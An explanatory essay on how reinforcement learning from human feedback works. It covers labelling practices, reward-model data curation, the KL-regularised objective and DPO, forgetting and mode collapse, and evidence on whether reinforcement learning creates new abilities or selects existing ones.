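Even a well-chosen pair of answers is only useful if labellers know what "better" means. OpenAI and Anthropic handled this very differently. OpenAI screened applicants partly on how well they spotted harmful answers, trained the people it hired, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room. It originally asked labellers to mark whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but they had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text, so it switched to narrower questions, such as whether the answer denigrates a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant.

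Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They wanted to test training methods and did not intend to define the terms for everyone. They also hoped that data from many points of view would be worth as much as a smaller set with more checking. They assumed that people who write well also judge well, so they chose workers by reading samples of their conversations and did not filter them by how often they agreed with the researchers. At one stage, though, about 20 people had produced some 80% of the data.

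Anthropic gave its workers one firm rule, that "lying isn't helpful". But it didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred answers with web links that didn't work. The resulting preference model had a similar weakness. In one test, it compared two answers to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted to not knowing and suggested a search, while the other confidently gave an explanation with several errors, including the wrong number of electoral votes. The model strongly preferred the second. The other cases where it strongly preferred the wrong answer were also failures of honesty. The researchers suggest that the model may have made these mistakes because people wrote the test answers, while it had trained only on text from language models. Both explanations could be true.

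It is tempting to attribute the gap between OpenAI's 73% agreement and Anthropic's 63% to the instructions. But OpenAI compared labellers with each other and Anthropic compared crowdworkers with researchers, on different tasks, so the gap can't settle the matter. A controlled experiment is more informative. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a project at the Chinese company Skywork AI, had the same annotators label three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help. They then trained a preference model on each set, starting from one that had already trained on a small curated dataset, and averaged its scores over several benchmarks:

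| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model, no new labels | 71.0 | |
| Only the conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for judging that pair | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, code execution and language models to consult | 74.2 | +3.2 |

Before any relabelling, the researchers checked that the three sets gave similar results, and the largest difference was 0.6 points. The gain from unaided labelling is smaller than that, so it could be due to chance. The written guidelines added 0.7 points, only slightly more than the original difference. Most of the improvement came with the full protocol, which required annotators to look up facts and run code. Careful instructions therefore seem to help more when they make annotators check an answer than when they only describe a good one.

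### Small curated sets against large uncurated ones

Checking answers this way is slow, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues wanted to apply it to the roughly 40 million preference pairs they had gathered from more than 40 public sources. Their method uses a small human-checked set, which they call gold, to guide language models that label everything else. It works in rounds:

1. They train a preference model on the machine-labelled pairs and test it on the gold pairs.
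2. For each gold pair, they search the unchecked pool for similar pairs. If the preference model got the gold pair wrong, they take eight. If it was right, they take fewer the more confident it was, for example four at 60% confidence and one at 90%.
3. Several language models label the new pairs. Each labelling prompt includes similar gold pairs as worked examples, and the models' votes decide the label.

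People checked more pairs as the rounds went on, and after eight rounds the team had about a million. It then processed the rest without people. A pair stayed unchanged if the best preference model so far agreed with its public label; if not, language models decided. A separate preference model, trained only on the human-checked pairs, also filtered the data, and 26 million pairs remained.

The human-checked examples improved the machine labels. In an experiment on the first round, filtering pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-checked pairs raised the score by 0.9 points compared with not showing them. Anthropic's 14 hand-written conversations had guided machine-made training data in much the same way.

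An early version of the dataset, which had 16 million pairs, gives the most direct evidence on whether a small curated set can beat a large uncurated one. The researchers started with a preference model trained on a filtered version of an earlier Skywork set of about 80,000 pairs. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve it. When they curated the additional pairs first, performance kept rising, and it rose most when they added the largest batch. About 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the mixture, were enough for a model with 8 billion parameters to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion.

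That last result is an average over six benchmarks: RewardBench, RMB, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and the two halves of PPE, one based on real people's preferences and the other on answers with a known correct choice. It compares models of different sizes and from different developers, so the data may not fully explain it. The failure of the 12 million uncurated pairs is better evidence that quality matters, because the researchers changed only the data in that comparison. Neither result shows that quantity is unimportant. The final 8-billion-parameter model, trained on all 26 million curated pairs, averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model.

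The new model improved partly by separating quality from style. RM-Bench includes a hard condition in which the worse answer has the more impressive style. An earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters was right 89% of the time when the better answer had the more impressive style, but only 42% of the time in the hard condition. The new 8-billion-parameter model scored 97% and 87%. Errors in the public labels had also limited performance. When the researchers reversed the labels on discarded pairs that their checks had found to be mislabelled and added those pairs back, the model improved again.

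All these benchmarks test whether a preference model picks the right answer from a fixed set, which is only a proxy for how well it trains a policy. Wang and colleagues found that preference models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring model didn't necessarily produce the best policy.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, also tested their preference models on policies. They tried to get more out of human effort in a different way, by collecting reasons as well as choices. Their preference model writes a critique of two answers and then names the better one, rather than outputting a score. Since there are only two possible verdicts, the model can often reach the right verdict with a bad critique, and training that rewards only the verdict will reinforce the bad critique too.

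Of the 60,000 pairs, 12,000 came from HelpSteer3 with human-written critiques, and the other 48,000 had only a label. A stronger language model, Qwen3.7-Max, turned the human critiques into lists of key points. A helper model learned to write similar lists for the remaining pairs, and another model checked the preference model's critiques against the lists. If a critique gets m points right, omits u and gets e wrong, its quality is 2m / (2m + u + 2e). For example, a critique with two points right, one omitted and one wrong scores 4/7, or about 0.57. The preference model receives this score as a bonus only if its verdict is also correct.

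A version based on Google's Gemma 3 12B averaged 70.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 67.4% for the same model trained on verdicts alone and 63.1% before training. Some of the gain over the verdict-only version may come from Qwen3.7-Max, which that version didn't use. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, Li and colleagues kept the 60,000 pairs and their labels fixed and varied only the number of human critiques, from none to 12,000. Results improved as the number grew.

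The preference model trained on critiques also gave better results when they used the preference models to train a small policy. On Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult user requests, the policy's score rose from 15.2 to 19.2 with the verdict-only model and to 21.4 with the critique-trained model. On IFEval, which uses a program to check rules like the one about the letter "g", the score fell from 84.8 to 83.7 with the verdict-only model but rose to 87.1 with the critique-trained model.

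## What does reinforcement learning on preferences add to pretraining and imitation?

A preference model only scores answers. To get better answers, developers train the policy to raise those scores, while the KL penalty keeps it near the reference model. This trade-off has an exact solution, which shows how much reinforcement learning depends on what the policy could already write.

### The objective and its exact solution

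For a prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · D_KL( π(y | x) ‖ π_ref(y | x) ).

The first term is the average score r of the answers y that the policy generates. The second is the KL penalty for diverging from the reference model π_ref, weighted by β. The policy barely moves if β is large, but with a tiny β, training maximizes the score almost regardless of how far the policy diverges.

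If training could choose from all possible policies, the best one would be

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x).

Each answer's old probability gets multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. (Some papers define β the other way up. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, for example, multiply the score by β and divide the penalty by it.)

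We can prove this by solving the second formula for r and substituting it into the objective, which gives β log Z(x) − β · D_KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so the objective is highest only when π equals π*.

Suppose a model can continue the moon-landing prompt in three ways, and β is 0.5. Each row below represents a kind of text, because any single text would have a far smaller probability.

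| Continuation | Old probability | Score | exp(score / β) | Product | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More requests, no answer | 0.90 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| A correct answer that is too hard for a child | 0.09 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| A correct answer that a six-year-old can follow | 0.01 | 3 | 403 | 4.03 | 0.72 |

The best answer's probability rises from 1% to 72%, and the penalty keeps it from reaching 100%. A policy that always gave this answer would score 3, but subtracting its penalty of 2.3 would leave 0.70. The mixture in the table has an average score of 2.28 and a penalty of 1.42, which leaves 0.86. Comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores, but this doesn't affect the result. Adding a constant to every score multiplies every product by the same factor, which cancels when they are divided by Z.

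Now suppose the good answer starts at one in a million, with the difference added to the first row. The multiplier is still 403, but the answer ends at about 0.03%. Even perfect training against a perfect preference model would produce a policy that almost never gives the answer people like best. Supervised fine-tuning has no such limit, because its loss depends only on how probable the demonstrated text becomes, however improbable it was before. Hand-written demonstrations help reinforcement learning mainly by making good answers more probable before it starts. If they raise a good answer from one in a million to one in a hundred, reinforcement learning with the same scores can raise it to 72%.

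A policy without a seed would do even worse than the formula suggests, because the algorithm learns only from answers the policy generates, and 100,000 samples would have about a 10% chance of containing one of these good answers. Developers could lower β instead. At 0.25 the multiplier is about 163,000, and the good answer's probability ends near 3%. But a weaker penalty also lets the policy move further from the text on which the scores are reliable, so real quality can fall while the score rises.

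### What demonstrations leave out

Supervised fine-tuning also has an objective over whole answers, in a sense, because the token losses add up to the negative log-probability of the demonstration. But it doesn't measure how good other answers are. Suppose a demonstration begins "In 1969, two astronauts landed on the moon." A model that puts too much probability on 1959 has a high loss on one token, while a model that favors "Two people landed on the moon in 1969" has a high loss on several, even though its sentence is fine. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes imitation as "local", with a loss on each token, and RLHF as "global", with a loss on the text. A preference model scores the finished answer, so it can penalize the wrong date without penalizing the harmless rewording.

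Comparisons also include the answers that people rejected. Lambert treats this as the core of RLHF in *How RLHF actually works*, a 2023 post in the newsletter Interconnects. His example is a harmful request. A developer can pair a standard refusal with any reply that complies and mark the refusal as better. Supervised learning can train on the refusal but has no easy way to use the fact that it was marked better than another reply.

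An early experiment by Askell and colleagues measured how much a model gains from training on rejected answers as well as good ones. For each of nine datasets, they trained one model to imitate the good answers and a preference model to score good answers above bad ones. They then checked how often each model picked the better of two new answers. The imitation model's pick was the answer to which it gave the higher average log-probability per token. On the three datasets where answers vary in quality by degree, such as pairs of summaries that people had ranked, the preference model did far better, and its lead tended to grow with model size. On the six datasets where answers are either right or wrong, the two models differed little.

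One of those six covered about 500,000 Python functions from public code, with tests that showed whether each generated version worked. Ranking 100 new attempts by preference score worked about as well as ranking them by the imitation model's probabilities. Askell and colleagues find the pattern fairly intuitive. When quality is a matter of degree, imitation must use either the few best examples or many mediocre ones. They also note that their code models had already seen a great deal of Python, which made imitation hard to beat. This 2021 experiment tests how well models recognise good answers, so it supports learning from comparisons but provides little evidence about reinforcement learning itself.

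The third difference is whose text the model trains on. In supervised fine-tuning, the model predicts each token after a stretch of correct, human-written text. In use, it continues its own text, which may already contain a mistake that no demonstration includes. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers, so it covers those situations. This is the standard argument for interactive training in robotics, where a car that has drifted towards the kerb must learn to steer back. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, doubt that the argument applies to language models, because a model can't take back a token it has already written. This objection is weaker for reasoning models, which often correct themselves partway through, but ordinary chat answers rarely contain such corrections.

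### Imitating answers the model doesn't know

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a more specific reason to distrust demonstrations in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023, and the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg developed it in an essay the same month. Suppose a prompt asks who spoke to the Apollo 11 crew from mission control during the landing, and a labeller looks it up and writes "Charlie Duke". If the model learned that fact in pretraining, the demonstration teaches it to state facts it has learned. If it didn't, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to make answering with a name more likely after questions of this kind. Over many such examples, the model learns to supply a name whether or not it has learned the right one. Conversely, a labeller who writes "I don't know" may teach the model to give that reply to questions it could have answered. Labellers can't avoid these mistakes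 because they can't see which facts the model has learned.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain when it is likely to be wrong, without anyone having to identify which questions it can answer correctly. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 3. If the model is right with probability p, guessing earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. A model with some internal signal of how reliable its answer is can learn to answer above that level and abstain below it. Demonstrations can't set such a threshold, because they are the same regardless of which questions the model can answer correctly.

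In 2021, Askell and colleagues raised a related worry about prompting. They wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, but feared that imitation would produce a convincing copy of an honest expert, which might imply that it could book a flight when it couldn't.

The argument is sound, but it needs a scorer that can distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and human comparisons often can't supply that. Anthropic's early preference model strongly favoured a confident, mistaken account of US elections over an honest admission of ignorance, and Lambert describes labellers relying on gut feeling to judge whether a date is right. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time on tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, against 41% for GPT-3. But Interconnects points out that the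 reinforcement learning step increased the rate compared with the SFT model. Since the facts were in the prompt, this doesn't directly test what happens when a model lacks a fact, but it does show that a preference score can reward invention.

### How much people preferred the result

InstructGPT dates from 2022 and its models are long obsolete, but it still provides one of the clearest head-to-head results on human preferences. Labellers compared answers to prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. They liked InstructGPT best, followed by the SFT model, GPT-3 with a well-chosen prompt, and plain GPT-3. InstructGPT beat the SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time. That figure is a better guide to what reinforcement learning added than InstructGPT's 85% win rate over plain GPT-3, which also reflects the effect of the demonstrations.

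OpenAI tried to make both of the weaker opponents good. For the prompted GPT-3, which lost to InstructGPT 71% of the time, two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text, and OpenAI chose one using the preference model's scores. OpenAI also used those scores to choose which version of the SFT model to keep. That model began to overfit after one pass through the demonstrations, meaning that it got worse at predicting new ones, but OpenAI trained it for 16 passes because both the scores and people's ratings kept improving. The SFT model therefore already benefited a little from the comparisons.

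However, the 73.4% doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. InstructGPT also learned from the labellers' rankings, so its training drew on far more human judgement than the SFT model's did. OpenAI didn't test what the labellers could have achieved by putting the same effort into writing more demonstrations. The judges had also provided the rankings used to train the preference model, although labellers who had produced no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate.

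### Can developers skip the reinforcement learning?

If the advantage comes from comparisons, there may be no need for a separate preference model or for reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 how to do without both, in a method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). Solving the formula for the optimal policy for the score gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x).

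The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the Z term cancels. That leaves a loss that involves nothing but the policy and the reference model:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

We can check this with the worked example. Training multiplied the best answer's probability by 72 and the middle answer's by 1.32. The ratio is 54.6, and its logarithm is 4. Multiplying that by a β of 0.5 gives 2, which is the difference between the two answers' scores of 3 and 1.

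Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum if the policy and the preference model can express the same set of scoring rules, the network can represent the optimal policy, and training finds it. They also argue from information theory that generating new answers with a policy and scoring them with a preference model can lose information from the original comparisons but can't add any, because no person has judged the new answers.

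In their experiments, though, sampling and scoring did help. They trained Pythia language models to summarise Reddit posts, using the DPO loss throughout so that a difference in algorithms couldn't explain the result. For the offline method, they trained a policy directly on the human comparisons. For the online method, they fitted a preference model to the same comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. They then sampled 25 summaries per post from the policy and trained it on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. With GPT-4o as the judge, the online method's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same with less data. Running the online method on a finished DPO policy improved that policy too, without any new human judgements.

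Their explanation is that judging an output is often easier to learn than producing one. The rule for recognising a good summary may be fairly simple, such as that it covers the main points and adds nothing false, while the rule for choosing every next word of one is complicated. A network tends to find a simple rule from limited data. The preference model learns the rule for judging, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that satisfies it. DPO has to learn the complicated rule directly from the same comparisons. Consistent with this, a preference model much smaller than the policy picked the best summary from a batch nearly as well as one the same size as the policy.

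If this explanation is right, the advantage should also vanish where judging is no easier than producing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first asked for two-word summaries, which are hardly more complicated to write than to judge, and the online method's advantage shrank to about 1 point. They then kept the full-length summaries but replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a particular human-written summary a text reproduces in order. To apply this rule, a model would have to know the human summary, and it could then write that summary out. The online method gave no improvement in this test, although another pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so there was room to improve.

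They also tested some rival explanations. If extra samples simply made training easier, adding prompts should help, but nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference. They don't claim to have ruled out every alternative, only that their explanation has the least evidence against it. All the experiments used summaries and fairly small models. Still, the two failed improvements are good evidence for their explanation, because most other accounts of why online training works give no reason to expect them.

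### New situations and old skills

Lambert's claim that RLHF generalises better than SFT has some early support. In 2023, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, compared the two on summarisation and instruction-following. Models trained with RLHF performed better on new kinds of input than models trained with SFT alone, and their advantage was larger when the new inputs differed more from the training inputs. This is among the most relevant early results here because the rewards came from a preference model.

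Much of the later evidence uses verifiable rewards. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task, then changed the rules, for example by giving the face cards new values. Models trained with reinforcement learning adapted, while SFT models tended to keep applying the old rules. The models trained with reinforcement learning still needed some SFT first, so that their answers were in a format a program could check.

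Two replies attribute much of this difference to the data. According to *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), SFT models memorise largely because every training prompt states the task in the same words. When the prompts varied and the demonstrations included written-out reasoning, SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on the decision-making tasks in the study. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise better than reinforcement learning if it gets as many sampled answers as reinforcement learning does and the dataset is mixed to include more of the unusual ways to solve a problem. Reinforcement learning gets some of this variety automatically, because the policy tries many answers to each prompt, whereas a demonstrator typically writes one. The memorisation may therefore come more from the narrow datasets people usually use for SFT than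 from imitation itself.

Reinforcement learning also seems to damage a model's existing abilities less than SFT does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on maths, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. They made dozens of versions with each method and tested them on six unrelated benchmarks. As the model got better at the new task, its performance on these benchmarks hardly changed with reinforcement learning but fell with SFT, most sharply after training on maths.

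The best predictor of this forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment, where the researchers could run training to completion, and 71% in language models. How much the parameters changed was a much weaker predictor.

The formula for the optimal policy helps explain why reinforcement learning changes the model less than SFT does. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. If the reward only marks answers as right or wrong, the always-correct policy closest to the original model keeps the two correct answers in their old proportion, at 75% and 25%. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning ends at this closest policy even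 without a KL penalty. SFT trains the model to match the demonstrations, so if they all use the rarer answer, the model has to change much more.

They checked this by giving SFT better targets. In the image experiment, they calculated which correct labels were closest to the original model's predictions, and a model trained on those labels with SFT forgot even less than one trained with reinforcement learning. SFT on data generated by a model already trained with reinforcement learning only matched reinforcement learning. They also compared four training methods on the chemistry questions, to separate the effect of using the policy's own answers from the effect of using bad answers. Training only on the policy's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used bad answers from another model caused about as much as SFT. Bad answers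 therefore don't seem to be what protects old skills, though they may still be informative about what people want.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also finds that SFT forgets more than reinforcement learning. This is surprising because SFT minimises a KL divergence in the direction that favours covering all the likely answers, while reinforcement learning minimises it in the direction that favours concentrating on a few, which would seem to cause more forgetting. In a simplified model with bell curves, reinforcement learning does forget more when the starting policy has a single peak, but it forgets less when the policy has several, which is probably closer to a language model.

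Shenfeld and colleagues rewarded only success on a task, so it isn't certain that their result applies to preferences. InstructGPT is a possible counterexample, because after RLHF it did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation, despite its KL penalty. OpenAI greatly reduced these declines by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and labellers liked the answers just as much. But InstructGPT had also been through 16 passes of SFT, so comparing it with GPT-3 can't separate the effects of the two stages.

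### Which regularities the policy picks up

A policy can often earn the same reward by following different rules, and its training examples may not determine which one it learns. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) tested what does, using GPT-2 to continue film reviews. Each prompt began with a rating out of 10, and a separate model rewarded positive text if the rating was above 6 and negative text if it wasn't. The researchers also added the word "review" to the prompts with high ratings, so the policy could get full reward in training by using either the rating, as they intended, or the presence of the word.

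They built several tasks like this, with different pairs of intended and accidental cues, and measured how easily a simple classifier could detect each cue from GPT-2's internal features before the reinforcement learning. When the training data didn't separate the two cues, the policy tended to rely on whichever was easier to detect. The researchers could correct this by adding prompts that had the accidental cue but not the intended one. The easiest intended cue needed no such prompts, and cues that were harder to detect needed more. The share of training prompts required was 1% in another task, 5% in the task with ratings, and 50% for a cue that depended on counting spaces.

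Even then, the policy often failed on prompts with only the intended cue, which never appeared in training. In the space-counting task with many corrective examples, it seems to have learned to write negative text every time. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, each task had only one accidental cue, and the researchers left out runs in which training failed. But earlier work had found the same tendency to rely on easy cues in supervised fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning didn't remove it. Some of the structure that appears during reinforcement learning therefore comes from pretraining, which determines which features are easiest for the policy to use.

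Pretraining can also affect the policy through the preference model. Christian and colleagues had ten leading preference models, some built on Meta's Llama and others on Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama models ranked words about individual achievement relatively high, while the Gemma models did the same for words about relationships. One developer had trained a model of each kind on the same preference data, and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest while the Gemma version favoured "Love". The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to such words. When Christian and colleagues trained their own preference models with identical data and settings, the difference was surprisingly durable. One-word answers are an artificial test,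 but a policy trained on these scores would learn a preference that no labeller had expressed.

### Lost variety

Kirk and colleagues found that models trained with RLHF generalised better than SFT models but gave much less varied answers when they answered the same prompt repeatedly. On some measures, their answers to different prompts were also more alike.

The formula for the optimal policy accounts for part of this. Two answers with equal scores keep their old proportions, so the objective doesn't reduce variety among equally good answers. But it does turn small differences in score into large differences in probability. If one answer scores 0.5 above another, people should prefer it about 62% of the time. With a β of 0.1, its probability relative to the other answer grows by a factor of 148. If the two started out equally likely, the optimal policy picks the higher-scoring one more than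 99% of the time, even though about 38% of people would prefer the other. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues make this point in the title of their 2026 paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Mode collapse is the usual term for when a model settles on a few outputs.

Labellers make the effect stronger because they tend to prefer ordinary text, even without being asked to. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that when two answers had been rated equally correct, people tended to prefer the one to which a base model assigned a higher probability. They call this typicality bias, and connect it to findings in psychology that people like what is familiar and easy to process.

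To see what this does to a policy, suppose the score is an answer's real quality q plus a bonus for typical text, α log π_ref, where α measures the strength of the bias. Putting this score into the formula gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(q(x, y) / β).

The bonus raises the old probabilities to a power greater than 1, which makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose three equally good jokes have old probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Without the bias, reinforcement learning would leave those probabilities unchanged. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the power is 6, and the probabilities become about 95%, 4% and 0.4%, so the policy produces the first joke almost every time.

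More careful labelling wouldn't necessarily prevent this, because a labeller with two equally good jokes still has to choose one, and even a slight preference for the familiar joke adds up over many comparisons. Zhang and colleagues propose changing the prompt to ask the model for several answers and their probabilities. This restored much of the variety without further training, so the model could still produce the less typical answers.

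## Does reinforcement learning create new abilities or select existing ones?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from training with verifiable rewards on maths and code, so it applies to reinforcement learning in general and only indirectly to training with human preferences. Researchers prefer these tasks because they can count correct solutions. If a model never solved a problem before training and solves it afterwards, it may have gained a new ability. It is much harder to tell when a model first became able to write a good explanation for a six-year-old.

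### Counting problems solved in k tries

A model that fails a problem once may still be able to solve it, so researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Suppose a test has two problems, and reinforcement learning changes a model's chance of solving each one as follows:

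| | Problem A, per try | Problem B, per try | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10% | 2% | 6% | 93% |
| After reinforcement learning | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Ordinary accuracy rises from 6% to 45%, but the base model could already solve problem A, so training only made that solution more frequent. The trained model can also no longer solve problem B. Selection typically looks like this, with a large gain at small k and none at large k. If training had instead raised the success rate on a problem from 0% to 5% per try, pass@100 on that problem would have risen from 0% to 99%, which would suggest that the model had learned something new.

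A large k also gives a model more chances to guess the right answer. Answers on AIME, an American maths competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. No finite number of samples can prove that a model never produces a solution, since it might produce it once in a billion tries.

### The case for selection

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained with verifiable rewards to the models they started from, on maths, code and problems with images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had only a few tries per problem, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of tries. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems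 in 128 tries than its trained counterpart did. In one of the researchers' own training runs, the share of training problems solved in one try (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 tries (pass@256) kept falling.

To check whether the base models were guessing, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The base model had solved 25 of these only rarely, but it had at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The trained model had at least one for 23 out of 25. The pattern was the same for coding problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

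They also found that the base model assigned fairly high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests it might have written them itself. That check used only two AIME problems, so it is weak evidence. A comparison with imitation is more informative. When a model learned to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, it beat its base model at every k. In these experiments, supervised learning extended what the model could solve and reinforcement learning didn't, contrary to the usual view that reinforcement learning discovers new solutions while imitation only copies existing ones.

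Less varied answers seem to explain only part of why the trained models fell behind. A model that keeps repeating one approach gains little from extra tries, so Yue and colleagues sampled more randomly from the trained model until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better but still fell short at large k. They left open whether much longer training would change the outcome.

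### Rewards that carry no information

If reinforcement learning mostly selects existing abilities, even a poor reward might work, as long as training happens to favour something useful the model already does. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Rewards* by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths version of Qwen2.5, with random rewards. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points, and rewarding only wrong answers raised it by 24.1.

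Part of the explanation is that this model already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers, even though it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. Its answers with code were right far more often than those without. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code. Making every answer begin "Let's solve this using Python" produced much of the gain without any training, raising accuracy to 64.4%. The same sentence made Llama and OLMo models less accurate, and random rewards generally didn't help those models either.

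Random rewards could favour code because of clipping, a feature of the training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more probable and the others less probable. With random rewards, these changes should cancel out. But clipping stops raising or lowering a token's probability once it has left a range around its old value, for example 80% to 120% of it. If a token has a probability of 90%, clipping stops decreases at 72% but never stops increases, because the top of the range is 108%, which no probability can reach. On average, then, random rewards can make common tokens more common. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, accuracy rose in some runs and fell in others, by chance.

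Other researchers dispute this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, describes evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test. Given 60% of each problem, the model could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the test, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On problems it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Other work in the review finds the clipping effect too small to matter and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping mainly changes how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible tokens. The benefit from spurious rewards isn't confined to Qwen, since *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that they also helped a Llama model, though only on two tasks.

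The prompts matter too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) reports that when OLMo-2 was trained with random rewards on strings of random tokens, the results differed sharply depending on whether the instruction "Solve the math problem" came before the string. A prompt can bring out useful behaviour that random updates then sometimes reinforce, so training can provide information even when the reward doesn't.

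*Checking the Checkers* treats the mechanism as an open question, which seems right, but none of the explanations requires the coin-toss rewards to have taught the model any maths. Correct rewards did appear to add something, because they had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, whose questions postdate the models' training data. Weak and spurious rewards changed accuracy there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. With correct rewards, the model also used code more at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in ordinary language.

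### Learning to combine skills

The best evidence that reinforcement learning creates new abilities comes from artificial tasks, where researchers know what a model has and hasn't seen. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model separate operations on strings, but no combinations of them. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one operation to the result of another, and the skill carried over to new settings. As Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths*, this is hard to describe as only making existing solutions more frequent.

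*OMEGA* (2025), a set of maths tests, seems to show the opposite. Its developers used reinforcement learning to train models on two skills separately. The models often reached over 69% accuracy on each skill, but almost always failed on problems that required both. On problems that needed a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

These findings are compatible because the training problems were different. In the string experiments, reinforcement learning gave the model practice at combining operations, while *OMEGA* kept every problem that needed both skills out of training. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also finds, within one study, that practising individual skills may not be enough for tasks that combine them, and that practising combined tasks improves the individual skills too. So reinforcement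 learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has, but it seems to need training problems that reward combining them.

### What the model can reach before training

Yue and colleagues used public maths and code benchmarks, and pretraining text is full of similar problems. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, suspected that this overlap was why the earlier study found only selection. To control what their models had seen, they pretrained small ones from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems, each needing 2 to 10 operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths and measured pass@128, counting a solution only if both its steps and its answer were right.

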